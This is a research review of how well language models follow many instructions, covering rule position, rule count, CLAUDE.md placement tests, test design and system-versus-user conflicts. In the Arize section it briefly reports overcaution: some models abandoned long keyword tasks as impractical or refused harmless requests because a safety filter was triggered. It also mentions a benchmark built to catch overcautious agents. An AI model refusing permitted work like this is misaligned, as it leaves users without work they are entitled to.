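Twelve rules is a short list for an agent, and Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* For their test, IFScale, they asked 20 models to write a business report that followed between 10 and 500 rules, all of the form "Include the exact word" followed by a keyword. The keywords came from annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers increased the number of rules in steps of ten, drew five random lists at each step, and searched the models' reports for the keywords.

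Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at 500 rules, included 68.9% of the words. The table gives results for it and five other models. The last three columns show the ratio of errors in the last third of the list to errors in the first third.

| Model | Words included: 100 rules | 250 | 500 | Primacy ratio: 100 rules | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
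| o3, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | 0.65 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94.6% | 67.9% | 44.6% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | 44.5% | 27.2% | 3.37 | 2.89 | 1.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline. In threshold decay, a model is nearly perfect up to some number of rules and then gets worse quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, followed this pattern and stayed nearly perfect through at least 150 rules. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had linear decay, a steady loss over the whole range. In exponential decay, most of the loss comes early. Llama 4 Scout included 54.4% of the words with 50 rules and 27.2% with 100, then levelled off below 10%.

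According to another model's grades, most of the reports stayed coherent as the lists grew, but those by o3 and o4-mini became noticeably less coherent. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to be a keyword to include them all.

### The primacy ratio

IFScale measures position bias by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. If a model misses 10% of the first third and 20% of the last third, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means position makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the model does better on the last third. Because the keywords come in random order, the last ones shouldn't be systematically harder than the first.

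Jaroslawicz and colleagues report almost no bias towards early rules in short lists. The ratio peaks at around 150 to 200 rules, then falls to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models in the longest lists. They interpret this to mean that models favour early rules when the number of rules is moderately hard to handle, but drop rules throughout the list when there are too many.

The ratios for short lists are too unstable to show much, because the models made so few errors. With 100 rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed eight words across all five reports. Six errors in the first third and one in the last would produce its ratio of 0.17. At this length, several models have ratios below 1 and others above 3, as one would expect if a few errors determined each ratio.

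The ratio of the error rate in the last third of the list to that in the first third declines in long lists partly because an error rate can't exceed 100%. When a model misses nearly everything, the two rates can't differ much. Llama 4 Scout missed 93.3% of the words with 500 rules, so even if it had missed every word in the last two-thirds of the list, its ratio would have been only 1.25.

A lower ratio doesn't always mean a smaller disadvantage for late rules. GPT-4.1's ratio fell from 1.67 with 250 rules to 1.29 with 500. If the error rate in the middle third was halfway between the other two, the model missed about 19% of the first third and 33% of the last third with 250 rules, and about 45% and 58% with 500. The gap is about 13 percentage points in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio rose slightly over the same range.

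IFScale is still reasonable evidence that many 2025 models favoured early keywords in long lists, but it doesn't show why. The models may have made less use of the later text, or they may have worked through the list roughly in order and ended the report too soon, leaving out the last keywords even if they had read them well.

Comparing thirds of the same list holds the number of rules constant, so its effect can't be mistaken for an effect of position. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) put up to 20 shuffled rules in the system prompt. The rules were typical of business writing, such as keeping paragraphs short or avoiding unsupported superlatives. They report that compliance varied with the type, number and position of the rules, with both primacy and recency effects.

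However, their score for each position averages over every prompt with at least that many rules. Position 1 therefore includes prompts of every length, while position 20 includes only the longest. Suppose a model follows 95% of the rules in 5-rule prompts and 80% in 20-rule prompts, regardless of position. With equal numbers of each prompt, the first five positions would average 87.5% and the rest 80%, which would look like a primacy effect. A recency effect would be more convincing because this distortion works against it.

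### Leaving a rule out or getting it wrong

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, the report doesn't contain the required word at all. In a modification error, it contains a variant, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability". For the airline's assistant, not grading a complaint would be an omission, while grading it by the right criteria in the wrong order would be a modification.

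With few rules, many models made omission and modification errors about equally often, but omissions dominated as the lists grew. GPT-4.1 made 1.9 omissions per modification with 100 rules and 5.4 with 500. Llama 4 Scout's ratio reached 34.9, meaning about 97% of its errors were omissions. The developers' complaint that agents skip rules rather than carry them out badly is therefore consistent with what we would expect from prompts with many rules.

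The test makes modifications rather unlikely, though, because a keyword has few close variants. An assistant can get a five-step procedure wrong in many ways, so the balance between the two kinds of error could be quite different there.

### Newer models and much longer lists

In 2026, Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the IFScale test on three of the original models and on newer ones, and published the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The original models' curves were similar to those in IFScale, within about 10 percentage points even at 500 rules. The newer models included all 500 required words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000.

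DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 rules and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to that length.

With the longest lists, models sometimes failed to complete the report, rather than just skipping individual rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some requests outright, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter. Arize had to remove potentially dangerous words from the vocabulary and retry many requests.

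The rerun shows that newer models can handle far more keywords. Arize didn't report a primacy ratio or any other measure of position, so it is unclear whether the words these models still miss come mostly from the end of the list.

Keyword tests also leave out most of what makes procedural rules difficult. A keyword can go anywhere in the report, has to appear only once, and is required whatever the report is about. The airline's three late rules depend on recognizing a legal threat, acting before every reply and keeping to a set order. In Vasileva's tests, compliance with rules that required particular words was among the slowest to decline, so a keyword test probably overestimates how well models follow other rules. Arize acknowledges that its results don't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long file.

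Even following 99% of instructions may not be good enough. A model told to include 5,000 keywords in a report would still leave out about 50. That hardly matters in a business report, but missing one record lookup in every hundred replies could matter a lot to an airline.

### Mixed rules and perfect answers

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used a stricter measure and a more varied set of rules. In Experiment 1, Eliav asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules, present every time, set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or prohibited particular words. The table shows the share of answers that followed every rule, each figure based on 160 answers.

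| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash still produced about three perfect answers out of 160 and Qwen 27B about one, so Eliav's description of a collapse to zero by 80 rules in every model is not strictly accurate. No model produced any perfect answers with 120 rules or more.

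If all rules are equally difficult, the formula $p^k$ implies that Sonnet 5, which gave perfect answers 93.8% of the time with 10 rules, followed each rule with a probability of 0.994. At that rate, 60% of its answers with 80 rules would have been perfect, but none were. By 40 rules, the implied probability had already fallen to 0.965. It fell even though most of the added rules concerned single words, which should have made the average rule easier.

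But the rules weren't equally difficult, and a single hard one is enough to reduce the share of perfect answers to zero. Eliav found the same collapse when counting only the five rules that were always present. The word-count range may be responsible, since an essay that must contain dozens of particular words is hard to keep short. Adding rules would then still cause the failures, but because the required words take up space in the answer rather than because the model forgets rules.

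Eliav also compared rules in the system prompt with the same rules in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 points for Qwen 35B. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 points for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

This comparison provides little evidence about late instructions, because the rules came before the essay task in both versions and the main change was their chat role. Some of Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures were also of a different kind. When Eliav wrote the rules as prose or as a table, the model often returned leftover text from checking the rules instead of an essay.

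### Why results for newer models differ so much

Several of these tests used GPT-5.5, so differences between models can't fully explain why the results disagree. GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 keywords in Arize's test but followed only 53% of the rules in Vasileva's 12-rule tasks.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) say one reason is how much of the answer a rule covers. They asked 17 models to draft documents. Some tasks supplied an outline and attached each rule to one section, such as requiring the history section to be in German. Other tasks had no outline, and every rule applied to the whole document. Their score runs from 0 to 1, combines many rules and gives most weight to the text rather than the outline.

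| Test | Rules | Measure | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arize | 5,000 required words | Share of words included | 99% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Each rule applies to one section | Weighted score | 0.96 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Every rule applies to the whole document | Weighted score | 0.71 |
| Vasileva | 12 varied rules | Share of rules followed | 53% |
| Vasileva | 7 varied rules | Share of answers that followed all | Below 50% |

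No model scored above 0.85 on the whole-document tasks, even though these contained far fewer rules. When Goldstein and colleagues held the number of rules in a section constant and added more elsewhere, GPT-5.5's score for that section fell by only about 1.5% per step, and Kimi K3's by 0.4%. The score of the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell by 5.5%. Strong models seem able to set aside rules that concern another part of the document, which they can't do with a rule that covers the whole answer.

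The scores support the explanation but don't prove it. The two kinds of task differ in other ways too, and GPT-5 nano scored higher on the whole-document tasks, 0.71 against 0.59. Another language model also judged whether responses followed many of the rules, and it agreed only moderately well with human graders.

This would help explain the results for GPT-5.5. The model has to attend to a required word at one point in the text, much like a rule for one section, while an exact word count or a fixed order of sentences constrains everything it writes. Such rules can also conflict, since adding a sentence to satisfy one may break another.

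The choice of measure widens the differences further. Arize counted the share of words included, while Eliav's main results count only perfect answers. A report with 4,950 of 5,000 words scores 99% on Arize's measure but would fail on Eliav's. Output limits also affect results. Vasileva allowed most models 4,096 output tokens for the answer and any reasoning. With 16,384 tokens, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second.

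These tests therefore don't establish a safe number of rules, but they do give developers a reason to consider a shorter prompt. The airline's record lookup is more like the whole-document rules than a keyword, because it applies to every reply. It might fail in a long prompt wherever it was placed. Only a test that moves the rule and keeps the rest of the prompt the same can show whether the failure is caused by the rule's position or by the long prompt.

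## What happens when the same rule is moved within a prompt

McMillan ran the most direct test of position in a working agent by moving one rule to different positions in CLAUDE.md, the file where developers keep a project's standing instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The rule told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. A single session could offer a dozen or more chances to follow or skip the rule, and a program checked each function for the comment.

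McMillan tested the rule at five positions in a 250-line file, running 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 per position, ten on each of five coding tasks. The whole study covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

| Line of the file with the rule | 2 | 63 | 128 | 187 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with the comment | 67.7% | 63.2% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

If position had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 83% of the time (p = 0.83). There was also no sign of a dip in the middle. Without the file, none of 524 functions had the comment, so the agent added it only because of the rule.

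McMillan's conclusion that the test rules out effects above about 6 percentage points, but not smaller ones, is too strong for the comparison between the top and the bottom of the file. The difference there was 5.9 points with a margin of error of 6, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to a drop of nearly 12 points. The true margin is probably wider, because 6 points is about what one gets by treating the 500 or so functions at each position as independent, and functions from the same session are not. But in McMillan's simulations, the test had a 99% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, so a drop as large as 12 points is unlikely.

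The length of the file made no detectable difference to compliance. With the rule near the top, compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length than for position, because a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of length by about ten to one and no such analysis supports the result for position. McMillan also tried the rule in the middle and at the bottom of the 100-line and 500-line files and found no sign that position mattered more in the longer one.

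### What mattered more than position

The task made a much bigger difference. Claude followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page but in only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar, a gap of 26.2 points, though each task produced 15 to 18 functions per session. This comparison can't show whether agents neglect rules when they edit. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code, but the tasks also differed in subject, in the files involved and in the kinds of function they needed.

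Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. With each additional function the agent wrote, the odds that it added the comment fell by 5.6% on average. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so if an agent follows a rule 70% of the time, the odds of compliance are 2.33. After ten more functions at the average rate of decline, the odds would be 1.31 and the compliance rate 57%.

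McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. The pattern appeared in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6 and in a second, larger codebase. But the decline was very uneven. In sessions with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent then went back to following the rule about half the time.

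The decline also depended on what the agent was writing. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent added a login system, but the odds of compliance fell by 17% per function when it built the analytics page. In that second task, compliance in files for interface components fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the 16th onwards, while compliance in files for pages and layouts stayed high.

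The airline's assistant could fail in a similar way, looking up the customer's record before the first few replies but only occasionally after that. A developer who saw only the later replies might blame the rule's position in the prompt.

Some of these omissions happened even though the agent had noticed the rule. The agent explicitly mentioned it in about 10% of sessions, and 28% of the functions in those sessions still lacked the comment.

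### Where Claude Code puts the file

According to Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, Claude Code delivers the whole CLAUDE.md file in a user message immediately after the system prompt, not in the system prompt itself.

Even line 2 of McMillan's file therefore came after Claude Code's own instructions and tool definitions. None of the five positions was at the start of the input, where theories of primacy predict the largest advantage. The file was also short, with 250 lines and roughly 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, at most a quarter of the length of the airline's 12,000-token prompt. The result is good evidence about moving a simple rule within a short block of standing instructions, but only weak evidence about placing one at the end of a very long system prompt.

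### Moving rules within a list

Purpura and colleagues put shuffled lists of up to 20 rules in the system prompt. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed early rules more often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral did better on late ones. The researchers suggest that similar architectures might explain why the second group favored late rules, but they couldn't check this because some of the models are closed.

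The preference for early rules is the less certain of the two findings, because late positions exist only in long lists. Claude's and Gemini's compliance rose sharply at position 19 and dropped abruptly at position 20, and it's hard to see why one place in a list should matter so much.

Chance may explain part of Gemini's lower score at position 20. Only about 200 of the 4,000 prompts had a 20th rule, and with 200 answers, a compliance rate of 80% has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The mix of rules could matter too, because the researchers could balance it only roughly across positions. Gemini almost always followed rules to use certain keywords, but it followed rules to use dashed lists only 42% of the time. A slightly larger share of difficult rules at position 20 would have lowered its score there even if position had no effect.

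Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found no consistent relation between position and compliance. They gave five open models 538 requests, each with up to ten shuffled rules, and used code to check the answers. The models generally followed rules in the middle at least as often as the first or last. However, the paper has no figures for each position, so readers can't tell how large an effect it could have missed. Position may also have affected individual models in opposite ways, as Purpura and colleagues found.

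Elder and colleagues found that compliance fell as they added rules, from 88% with two rules to 66% with ten for Llama 3.3 70B. They attribute part of this to soft conflicts, which are pairs of rules that a model can follow together but often doesn't, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure these, they gave the model two rules at a time and counted how often it broke at least one. Prompts with more difficult pairs had lower compliance, though the correlation weakened from −0.79 with two rules to −0.37 with ten.

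Soft conflicts could easily look like a position effect. Developers often try to fix a fault by adding a corrective rule at the end of the prompt. If the new rule partly conflicts with an existing one, the model may skip it wherever they put it.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) report the clearest effect of order in *Order Matters*. They gave models seven rules at a time and arranged each set in 12 orders, ranging from easiest first to hardest first. They ranked the rules by how often models broke each kind. Every version of a prompt had the same rules, so the number and content of the rules can't explain the differences in compliance. The table shows compliance for Llama 3 8B, which had one of the largest effects.

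| Kind of rule | Easiest first | Hardest first |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the answer | 28.2% | 67.1% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% |
| All rules | 53.3% | 61.0% |

Putting the hardest rules first moves the easy ones down the list. Primacy would therefore explain why compliance rose so much for the language and punctuation rules and fell for the content rules. It doesn't explain why length rules, which were among the hardest, hardly benefited from moving up, or why compliance with format rules improved even though they were fairly easy and so tended to move down. The overall gain was smaller for some other models, at about 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

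These results fit the preference for early rules that Purpura and colleagues found in Llama models. They contrast with the results of Vasileva, who tested lists of up to 12 rules and found no consistent bias.

### Moving a block of examples

Developers also put worked examples in prompts to show the model what kind of answer they want. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same block of five examples between four places in the input of ten open models. The places were the start and end of the system prompt, the start of the user's message, and the end of that message, after the question.

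On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the models averaged about 69% with the examples in any of the first three places, 45% with them after the question, and 34% without examples. The researchers detected no difference between the start and the end of the system prompt, but with only ten models, they could have missed a small one.

Cobbina and Zhou recommend no single place for the examples, since the best one varied with the model and the task. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, did best with examples in the system prompt, while Llama 3 70B generally did best with them at the start of the user's message. On a set of arithmetic problems, moving the examples from the start of the system prompt to after the question made Llama 3 3B perform worse but greatly improved the 70B version's performance.

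Examples at the end of the system prompt, which comes before the question, worked as well as examples at the start, so the large loss on MMLU doesn't imply that late instructions fail. Examples also serve a different purpose from rules. A model can answer an exam question without examples, but the airline's assistant can't infer a private routing rule from the customer's message.

### Why the tests disagree

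The table compares these tests with the earlier one by Vasileva.

| Test | What moved | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| McMillan | One rule in a 250-line file | None detected, though a moderate drop towards the bottom is possible |
| Purpura and colleagues | Up to 20 rules in the system prompt | Three families did better on early rules, three on late ones |
| Elder and colleagues | Up to ten rules | No consistent relation |
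| Zeng and colleagues | Seven or nine rules, sorted by difficulty | Hardest first was generally better, by up to about 8 points with seven rules |
| Vasileva | Up to 12 rules | Almost none |
| Cobbina and Zhou | Five worked examples | On MMLU, only the place after the question was worse |

None of the tests that moved rules used a prompt nearly as long as a large agent's. McMillan's file had a few thousand tokens, and the prompts that Purpura and colleagues used averaged 222 words. In a prompt that short, the first and last rules are close together, and the model may have little trouble using both. In the keyword test IFScale, late words failed more often mainly in lists of around 150 or more, which suggests that a bias against later items can appear once the list is long enough.

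In Vasileva's tests, models broke more than half of the rules in lists of eight but showed no consistent position bias. This is evidence against the idea that position matters only when a model has more rules than it can handle. The bias may depend on the amount of text rather than the difficulty of the rules, but the tests that moved rules didn't cover a wide enough range of lengths to find out.

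Averages across models can also hide effects. If one model follows early rules 8 points more often and another follows late rules 8 points more often, their average shows no bias. A finding for one model may also not hold for later models in the same family. Purpura and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on late rules, whereas in McMillan's results Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better on rules near the top of the file, though that difference may be due to chance.

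The kind of rule probably matters more than its place. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which tested rules about how to carry out a task, a rule's content mattered about four times as much as its position in the input. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that models followed formatting rules less often when they also had a task to do, and that compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. System prompts often list steps in the order the model should carry them out, so the last rule in the prompt may also govern the last thing the model does. If the model fails to follow that rule, it could be because it stopped too soon, and the failure could be misread as an effect of the rule's position in the prompt.

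Detecting a difference of a few points also takes a large sample. With 20 runs at each position, a developer would have only about an 11% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% compliance. Some tests that small would also show a difference just by chance.

In prompts of up to a few thousand tokens, position probably makes little difference to strong recent models on average, though it can matter a great deal for particular rules and for smaller models. Whether a later position helps or hurts depends on the model. These tests don't reliably predict the effect in a 12,000-token prompt, so the developer has to test that prompt.

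### Checking that the rule reaches the model

Before testing where a rule works best, a developer should check that the model receives it. *Check what your agent actually receives* (Sarajčić, 2026) describes an audit of Optimum Codegen, a system of coding agents. The team had written 31 rules for the agents over about a year, but only one reached the model. The agents had been working from a one-line system prompt that gave their role and asked for a typed result.

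Two faults together caused this. Most rules were in definitions that loaded only when a program started an agent by its role name, and a rewritten program had stopped passing the name. Other rules came from files that CLAUDE.md imported, but a formatting tool had added a backslash to the path, so the import failed. Neither fault produced an error message, so agents that had never received the rules looked as if they were ignoring them.

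Sarajčić recommends putting a canary, a unique and meaningless string, in each source of instructions and asking the model to list every canary it can see. If a canary is missing from the answer, its file probably didn't reach the model. The developer should also print the full command that starts the agent, and ask the model for the heading and first line of each instruction document. Asking the model whether it follows a certain rule is less useful, because it will probably say yes.

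In Claude Code, the /memory command lists the instruction files loaded in a session, and the InstructionsLoaded hook can log when and why each one loads. Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the model receives it, so a canary in one would be missing even if the rest of the file had arrived.

For the airline's assistant, a canary should go at the very end of the system prompt, next to the three late rules, because one at the top wouldn't reveal that a program had cut off the end. The developer should also confirm that the assistant has the tools its rules require, since it can't do a mandatory record lookup without the lookup tool.

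### Moving the rule and nothing else

A common mistake is to change a rule's wording and position together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that kept trying to use file tools it didn't have. Adding an instruction not to call them, below an emphatic order to read a file, fixed two of four failing cases. A version at the top of the section fixed all four. The paper attributes much of the improvement to position, but the second version was also far more forceful and stated that it overrode the other instruction. With only four cases and both changes made at once, we can't tell which change helped.

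A developer who moves a rule to test the effect of position should copy it word for word and keep its chat role the same, because wording alone can have a large effect. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), moving the target of an exact-count instruction later in the same instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points across nine models. Moving a rule from the system prompt to the user's message changes both its role and its position. References such as "after the step above" may stop making sense when the rule moves, so it's best to remove them before the test.

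A result from one wording may still not hold for another. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small Gemma 4 model pairs of documents that recommended different answers. Swapping both the documents' order and the answers they recommended cancelled out any preference for a particular word. The model favoured the first document in all ten templates, but the strength of the preference varied about fivefold with the wording. If a rule is important, it's worth repeating the whole test with a second phrasing.

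The simplest design for the airline would place the record-lookup rule at the top of the prompt, a quarter of the way down, in the middle, three-quarters of the way down and at the end. A more efficient design divides the prompt into five blocks and rotates them. If the original order is ABCDE, the other versions are BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Each block appears in each position once, so the same runs test every rule in the prompt. This works only if the blocks make sense in any order.

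Two further versions of the prompt help identify the cause. One leaves the rule out, to show how often the assistant acts as the rule requires without being told to. The other keeps the rule but removes most of the other rules. If the assistant follows the rule in the short prompt but skips it at every position in the long one, the prompt's length or the number of rules is a more likely cause than the rule's position. If it skips the rule even in the short prompt, the developer should look at the wording, the tools or the rule itself.

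All versions should use the same set of customer messages, because McMillan's results varied far more between tasks than between positions. The set should also include messages to which the airline's routing instruction doesn't apply, because an assistant that sends every customer to a human would handle every legal threat correctly. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect workplace rules, includes versions of each task without the rule, in which the action is allowed, to catch agents that are too cautious.

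### Scoring the answers

Code is usually the best way to check whether the assistant followed a procedural rule. For the record lookup, a program can check the log for a call with the right customer number before each reply. For the rating protocol, it can check that the three scores appear in the required order and lie between 1 and 5. It should count missing ratings separately from ratings in the wrong order.

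Using another language model as the judge adds errors. Elder and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers several times and then picked the version that seemed to follow the most rules. With ten rules, this raised compliance by about 4 points when a language model picked the version and by 8.5 points when code did. The judge model was right about individual rules only 73% of the time. Errors like these would make a real difference between positions harder to detect, or create a false one if the judge were stricter about some answers than others.

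### How many runs to make

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For two positions with true compliance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of independent runs at each position is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The two $z$ values set the acceptable risk of error. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual choices of a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Telling 70% from 80% then takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 runs per position. Five positions would need about 1,450.

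| Compliance rates to tell apart | Runs per position |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

These numbers are for a single comparison chosen in advance, such as top against bottom. Five positions make ten possible pairs, and a developer who checks them all is more likely to find a difference by chance. Dividing the 5% risk by ten corrects for this, but telling 70% from 80% then takes about 490 runs per position.

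The runs also have to be independent. Twenty replies in one session aren't twenty independent tests of the record lookup, because an assistant that skips it once may well skip it again. If each session has $m$ replies and the outcomes of any two replies in the same session have correlation $\rho$, the total number of replies has to grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 replies per session and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 6.7, so the developer would need about 97 sessions per position rather than 15.

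Sending the same message 290 times would measure the effect of position on that message very precisely, but would show little about messages from other customers. A varied set of messages is better. Using the same set at every position usually reduces the number of runs needed, because each message is compared with itself across positions.

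## How later messages weaken a system prompt

Later messages can weaken a system prompt in two ways. They can contradict it, as when a customer tells the airline's assistant to skip the record lookup and just answer the question. Even if they don't dispute the rules, they can add text between the rules and the point where the model is writing. In very long sessions, compaction also replaces old messages with a summary, which may leave out some of the rules.

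### The instruction hierarchy

AI companies try to resolve conflicts between instructions by training models to rank them by source. In the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a version that places developer messages between system and user messages. Models have to learn the ranking in training because chat roles reach them only as marker tokens.

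*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that six models mostly failed to rank the system message above the user's. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, putting one constraint in the system message and the other in the user's message. For example, the system message might ask for at least 10 sentences and the user for fewer than 5. When a prompt contained only one constraint, the models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When it contained two, the average share of responses that satisfied only the system message's constraint ranged from 10% for Qwen-7B to 46% for GPT-4o mini.

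Telling the model in the system message that it must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's compliance rate on short prompts from 47% to 64%, the best result of any model. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o, for example, averaged 41%, lower than its smaller version. Presenting a constraint as the view of an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than putting it in the system message.

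These models are now old. A more basic limitation is that the system message always came before the user's message, so a model that followed the user may have ignored the roles or simply favoured later text.

### Separating role from position

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. Each of their 1,080 scenarios had a task and up to five instructions that no single reply could satisfy together, such as five different ways to capitalize the names of data fields. The instructions concerned which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format the output, the order of three steps, or whether to refuse an action.

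An instruction could arrive in the system message, a user message, a tool result or a saved note from an earlier session. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning both on and off, which brought the total to 26 configurations. They used code to score 1.89 million replies.

The table shows how often the models followed the first of two conflicting lines, given as a range across each model family's configurations. It counts only decided replies, meaning those that followed one line or the other.

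| Where the two lines were | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the message with the task | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| In two separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Both in the system message | 64–76% | 77–89% | 67–71% |
| First in the system message, second in a later message | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

When two lines shared a message, every model usually followed the first. Putting them in separate messages reduced how often the models followed the first line by 20 to 61 percentage points, and in 16 of the 26 configurations they then favoured the later line. The lines were short, and separating them added little more than the markers between messages, so distance is unlikely to explain the drop, and the message boundary itself seems to matter.

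One plausible reason is that people in conversation often use a new message to change an earlier request. Laddha and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may treat lines that come after the task as corrections. On Qwen 3, the later of two lines did 17 to 29 points worse when both came before the task than when the task came first or between them.

The results for two lines in the system message are the most relevant to late instructions. The first line had the advantage there, but the labels may have contributed, because the published example labels the first line as the operator's policy and the second as repository configuration. However, the test with both lines in the task's message also favoured the first line, and it ran the lines in both orders.

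When two rules in a system prompt contradict each other, the model is therefore likely to follow the earlier one. Suppose the airline's prompt says near the top to answer every question immediately, and the developer later adds the record lookup at the end. The assistant will probably keep answering immediately. The developer can remove the contradiction by rewriting the earlier line, but not by adding a new one at the end.

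### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Qwen models usually followed a later message over a policy at the start of the system message, while gpt-oss models usually followed the policy. OpenAI's hierarchy training would explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it does, because the two families also differ in chat format and there are only two gpt-oss models.

The gpt-oss result leaves out the many replies in which the models took no action. When Laddha and colleagues counted those replies too, the larger model followed the policy in 51% of cases and the smaller one in 35%. In a separate test on tool calls and file writing, they surrounded each instruction with realistic text, including a system prompt of about 200 words, which lowered the rate at which gpt-oss followed the policy by 15 to 30 points. The airline's system prompt is many times longer, so its rates may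 be lower than those in the table.

The system role even seemed to reduce compliance with rules about tool calls and file writing, such as the airline's record lookup. In all 26 configurations, models followed a policy 6 to 49 points less often when it came first in the system message than when the same labelled text came first in a user message. However, these models' chat formats also put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative to those definitions as well as its role. In output-format tasks, which had no tools, no configuration showed this drop, and on gpt-oss the developer role raised compliance by 11 to 14 points.

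Reasoning had no consistent effect on how well models followed a policy in the system message. It increased compliance for four of the five Qwen 3 models but reduced it for five of the seven Qwen 3.5 models. Reasoning helped more when each instruction had an explicit priority number. It raised the share of decided replies in which the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the higher-priority instruction from 76% to 95%.

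At most 2.9% of the models' decided replies pointed out a conflict or hedged, according to a keyword search. A developer who reads only the replies would therefore see a missing lookup but seldom an explanation for it.

The study covers only open-weight models, and companies may add their own instructions or processing to hosted ones. Most of the study's instructions were a single line, and all of them directly contradicted each other. Its findings can explain why an assistant skips the lookup after a customer says not to bother with it, but not why it fails to grade a complaint from a customer who only describes a lost suitcase, since nothing in that message conflicts with the rating protocol.

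### Drift over a session

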